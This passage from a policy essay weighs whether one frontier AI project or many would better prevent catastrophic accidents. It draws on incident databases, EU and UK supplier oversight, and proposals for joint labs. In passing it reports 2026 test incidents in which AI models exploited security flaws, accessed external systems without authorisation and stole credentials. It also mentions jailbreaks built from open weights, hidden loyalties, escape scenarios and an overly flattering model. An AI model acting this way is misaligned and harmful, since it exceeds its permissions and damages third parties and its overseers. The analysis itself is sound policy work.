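Counting entries in public databases may be no better than individual stories for comparing market structures, because one accident can be entered several times. The OECD's automated monitor collects news about AI incidents and summarises it with AI. On 6 August 2026 it recorded Meta's accident twice. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorised changes to the other company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026)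 reports that no damage occurred. Four days later, a third entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), covered Meta together with OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting these entries would treat one accident as three, and one common cause as several separate problems.

Press attention also distorts the totals. Cen and colleagues collected 35 documents from 18 publishers about the Hugging Face break-in, while about 80% of the relationships they recorded in any month appeared in only one document. An accident at a famous developer is more likely to enter a database than the same accident at an unknown one. A sector of many small companies could therefore look safer than a consolidated one just because fewer journalists covered it.

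Most records also don't include how much the models were used. A developer that reports 20 incidents has a lower rate than one that reports five if it handles ten times as many requests. Anthropic's first review is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Six of 141,006 were harmful, or about one in 23,500, though the company later found that its search had missed some tests with internet access. No total is available for the tests that Irregular ran for OpenAI, Meta and Google, so nobody can say whose models were most likely to attack a real target when they could reach one.

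Developers that search harder for incidents also find more of them. Anthropic has acknowledged more incidents at Irregular than any other developer, but it has described by far the largest search. A regulator that penalised companies for the number of accidents they reported would discourage the kind of review that found these incidents. The airline reporting scheme that Perrow admired avoided this problem by giving immunity to most people who admitted mistakes.

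A harder problem is that severe events are rare. The worst effects that Anthropic identified in July were stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, which is serious for the company concerned but far from catastrophic. As with nuclear meltdowns, a few years without a disaster prove little. Even if the risk of a disaster were 50% every year, the world would have had a one in 16 chance of avoiding one in the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

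## Arguments for a single frontier project and for many

Incident records cannot show which market structure would prevent a catastrophe, so advocates of one frontier project and of several rely mostly on reasoning about how developers would behave under each structure. Some of them mainly fear war, dictatorship or high prices rather than accidents, so a good argument for their position may still be weak on accident risk.

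### Proposals for a joint or national project

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should run an AI laboratory together. They say disarmament would not work for AI because a country that gave up advanced AI would also give up new medicines and economic growth. Since a model is software, the leading country could give its rival a copy at almost no cost, but each country might secretly keep a better one. They therefore propose merging a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one and giving the merged laboratory enough talent and public money to stay ahead of everyone else. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country.

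Proponents of a laboratory shared by two countries mainly want to prevent a war over AI. They also argue that the laboratory could manage the risk of AI escaping human control more responsibly, because neither country would have to neglect safety to keep up. However, both countries' models would inherit any flaw in the base model. The plan also works only while the laboratory is the best in the world, so a strong private rival would pressure it to hurry.

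The US and Chinese governments are a long way from such a project. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that their proposed talks on AI risk should remain a modest exchange of technical advice and should not cover access to American models.

Other proposals would put governments in charge. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the research organisation Forethought explores whether several governments should develop AGI together, though it describes most of the series as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving AI to a few very rich owners. The R Street Institute opposes government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution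 brings calls for central control. This dispute is mostly about who should hold power over AI.

### What one project could pool

The most detailed comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers replacing several Western projects with one. A single project could bring together the best safety researchers and pool the computing power now split among separate companies. If this increased its lead over China, it would have time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and a larger bureaucracy might slow the Western project. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

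Pooling resources can also increase the danger. Vipra and Korinek (2023) note in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that a few highly profitable developers could build more powerful models sooner than many poorer ones could. A merger would therefore improve safety only if the new project spent enough of its extra money and computing power on precautions.

A single project would also have fewer sites where a security lapse could allow theft. Suppose thieves have an independent 5% chance of stealing a model from each of five projects. The chance that they succeed at least once is about 23%, so theft would be less likely with a single project even if they had a 20% chance of stealing its model.

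Forethought doubts that a single project would have such a clear security advantage. It would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks, and some weak points, such as staff and buildings, increase with a project's total size. A government could also provide strong security for several projects. Forethought thinks a single project would probably do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal from it and would have an even stronger motive.

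Vipra and Korinek also report AI safety researchers' view that a few developers are easier to monitor. Vipra and Korinek reply that a concentrated industry has more money at stake and more influence over its regulators, a danger that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac illustrated.

A single frontier project would not keep dangerous abilities in one place for long, either. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a much better model that cost just over $5 million to train, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use this example to argue that cheaper followers will keep catching up. They estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier. If so, inspectors of a single frontier project would have about six months before they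 also had to worry about many other developers.

Followers can also weaken the leaders' safeguards. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used the published parameters of Meta's Llama to design attacks that worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Even a careful single project could therefore be exposed by another developer's release.

Another argument for consolidation is that market power lets a company be more cautious, because with few competitors it can wait. Goldstein and Salib make a related argument about innovation, based on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them trying, but not so much that rivals immediately capture the profits. With about four leading firms and many close followers, today's AI market may be near that level of competition.

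Goldstein and Salib do not claim that market power also pays for safety; they call the existential risk from AI "orthogonal" to market power and leave it aside. One could extend their reasoning to safety, because long tests also cost money. But it could also count against consolidation, because the innovation that market power pays for may include more dangerous abilities.

Vipra and Korinek suggest that a monopoly might reduce accidents because monopolists usually charge more and sell less, which may be a good thing if the product has harmful side effects. However, they also expect a monopolist to invest less in quality, because its customers cannot easily leave. A monopoly might therefore lead to fewer deployments, each with a higher chance of going wrong.

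### What rivals could notice or try

Forethought's main safety argument for several projects is that rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's mistakes. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. A single project could promise to publish its risk analyses and accept outside checks, but its leaders or the government could later drop that promise. Rivals would keep looking for faults because it is in their interest.

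The testing incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, support this argument. The argument is weaker for models that developers use only internally, because rivals cannot examine them. A single project with close government ties might keep even more of its work secret.

Forethought also worries that someone inside a single project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. That would be a deliberate grab for power, not an accident, but if no outside expert could detect a hidden loyalty, an accidental flaw might also go unnoticed.

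Several projects could try different safety methods. Goldstein and Salib write that even leading experts cannot predict how AI will develop, so the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets. Those bets are on better products, and when they fail they mostly waste money. A single failed bet on how to control a very powerful model could cause a catastrophe, and the other projects' better methods would then come too late. Having a variety of methods is therefore most useful when developers can test them on weaker models first.

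With more projects, no single set of judgments would apply everywhere, either. Vipra and Korinek imagine a widely used model that predicts demand for consumer goods from gender stereotypes, leading many companies to make too much of some products and too little of others. Separate developers might not all make this mistake, although the experiments on correlated errors suggest that many would.

If a model escaped, other developers' systems might help to contain it. This would be an advantage of having several developers if defending computers were about as easy as attacking them, because several systems of similar ability could be used against the escaped model. If attacking were much easier, the first escape could do irreversible damage before other developers could respond, and additional developers would only add to the risk. Nobody knows which will be true of future models, and for weakest-link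 catastrophes this question matters more than most others in the debate.

In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues for as much competition as possible, but concedes that having many frontier laboratories may make loss of control and theft more likely. He accepts this risk because he thinks concentration is certain to produce stagnation and worse products, while a competitive market can correct itself.

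Frazier's main historical example is the American telegraph company Western Union, which dominated its market for decades. In the 1880s, a ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States, while a twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England. This is good evidence that a monopoly can overcharge, and Frazier adds that the company neglected its network. But a new technology eventually gave customers a better alternative. A market can correct ordinary AI accidents in a similar way, as long as there is still time to do so after the first serious one.

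Forethought tentatively opposes a single project, mainly because it fears that a small group controlling the only advanced AI could stage a coup and rule permanently. It is much less certain about accidents. It expects that a single project would do little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because China would probably speed up and because regulation could restrain several Western projects without merging them. Someone who cared only about accidents could therefore accept its argument about power and still be undecided.

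### When a provider is too important to switch off

Frazier notes that governments regulating a concentrated industry have to avoid driving its few suppliers out of business or reducing what they supply. This suggests that AI regulators might not dare to switch off a dominant provider's model even after finding a dangerous fault.

Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of costing each customer $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. Switching the model off for repairs costs a customer $2,000 if it can move to another provider, and $50,000 if it cannot. Switching off is clearly right if customers can move. If they cannot, leaving the faulty model running is cheaper, and a sensible regulator might allow it. The decision therefore depends on whether customers have an alternative. The provider's size makes no difference by itself, because the danger and the disruption both grow with the number of customers.

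A provider's size matters if the danger doesn't depend on how many customers the model has, as with a model that might escape. Switching off a model with a million customers is far more disruptive than switching off one with a thousand, but it prevents the same catastrophe. In that case, a dominant provider would have a stronger reason to delay a shutdown, even if all its customers had substitutes.

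A provider can often withdraw only the faulty version of a model, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier GPT-4o after an update made the model too flattering. This does not help if the earlier version has the same fault. A single owner can also act quickly, as EDF did when it found cracks in its reactors' pipes, though EDF had other sources of electricity.

Even with many providers, customers can switch away from a faulty model only if other providers have spare capacity and models without the same fault. If a fragmented sector relied on one popular open-weight model, its customers could be worse off than those of a single provider, because nobody can switch off all the downloaded copies.

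Dependence also gives the provider power over its customers. Vipra and Korinek warn that a provider might cut off businesses that compete with it, which could ruin companies that had built their products on its model. The same dependence would make a regulator hesitate to order a shutdown.

In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Even a reliable off switch would not make a shutdown less expensive for customers. The argument that this expense would deter a shutdown is still a prediction, since Anthropic could stop its security tests after the 2026 incidents without cutting off any customers. It is plausible for any provider whose customers have no tested alternative.

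### Common rules and shared warnings

Developers can stay separate and still follow the same safety rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. In August 2026 the European Commission used its new powers under the Act for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

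Common rules help most against weakest-link catastrophes if they bind the least careful developer, since a developer beyond the law's reach could still cause one. The rules' effect on threshold catastrophes depends on what they require. If every developer must use the same method, all may share its blind spots. Frazier similarly warns that heavy regulation can lock in less safe designs and tests. A rule that sets the required result and lets developers choose how to reach it would avoid some of this problem.

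Rules can also consolidate the sector unintentionally. Vipra and Korinek observe that some legal duties, such as explaining an algorithm's decisions, have largely fixed costs, which large companies can afford more easily. A strict safety rule might therefore drive out small developers.

Competition law may make it harder for developers to write common rules themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei has asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let rivals coordinate on safety. A waiver limited to safety could allow a joint pause or a shared test while companies still compete on price. Regulators would have to watch for companies using safety agreements to keep out new competitors.

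*China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) argues that the United States and China could exchange incident reports and test models together without having the same laws, and compares this to Soviet-American cooperation on nuclear safety. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that U.S. states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

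Other developers learn nothing from a report that only officials see, so someone has to pass on the cause without revealing trade secrets or helping criminals. If that works, reporting can reduce both kinds of catastrophe. A developer that hears about a rival's near miss can fix the same weakness in its own systems before it causes irreversible harm. Several similar reports can also reveal a shared cause, such as the testing firm behind many of the 2026 incidents. But if no near miss comes before a catastrophe, reporting cannot give any warning of it.

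### Critical suppliers and tested backups

Financial regulators already supervise some outside suppliers whose failure could affect many banks at once. The EU does this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the UK has a separate system for "critical third parties". By early December 2026, neither had designated a specialist AI developer:

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
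| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | 9, in July and November 2026 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | No | No |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon are on both lists as cloud suppliers, although they also sell access to AI models. UK oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Supervising Google's cloud therefore does not necessarily mean supervising its Gemini models.

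Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for the EU list in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The criteria include a supplier's importance to the financial system and whether banks have suitable alternatives. An EU overseer can demand information, inspect a supplier, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose fines. In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and those suppliers must identify and manage the risks to their important services, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*.

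These rules mainly protect against threshold catastrophes. They help because a supervisor can see that hundreds of banks depend on the same supplier, which a bank can't tell from knowing its own suppliers. The rules would do little about a weakest-link catastrophe, because they cover services to financial firms and not a developer's internal experiments. They also leave out hospitals and other users outside finance. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control may be limited even over the suppliers on the EU list.

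Designation could increase the dependence that the rules are meant to address if banks treated it as a mark of quality and abandoned smaller suppliers. Business Quarter reports that AI companies have expressed interest in joining the EU system, perhaps because supervision would reassure customers.

Banks remain responsible for coping with a supplier's failure. DORA requires them to have tested plans for leaving a supplier that supports a critical function, but it does not require them to keep a second supplier running at all times. The British payments company Form3, itself on the UK list, runs its services on several clouds at once. Each cloud already carries real work, so the company does not have to rely on an untested switchover.

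A bank could do the same with AI by sending some of its routine work to a second model every day. This would reveal differences between the models and show whether staff could manage the switch. It would also make it easier for a regulator to order the main model shut down. But many banks might choose the same backup and overload it. Supervisors are better placed to notice this danger than any one bank.

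Tested backups reduce the risk of a threshold catastrophe if the two models and their infrastructure fail independently, but they do not stop a dangerous model from escaping. Requiring every bank to use two frontier developers might increase the risk of an escape by giving companies more money to join the race.

A backup does not have to come from the frontier, however. If Goldstein and Salib are right that open-weight models are only about six months behind, one could handle much of a bank's routine work during an emergency. The bank could run the model on its own computers, so it would keep working during an outage at the main provider. Its errors might also overlap less with the main model's, as one of the earlier experiments suggested, though it would probably be less accurate. Such a backup could give banks some of the protection of a fragmented sector without adding another developer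 to the frontier race.
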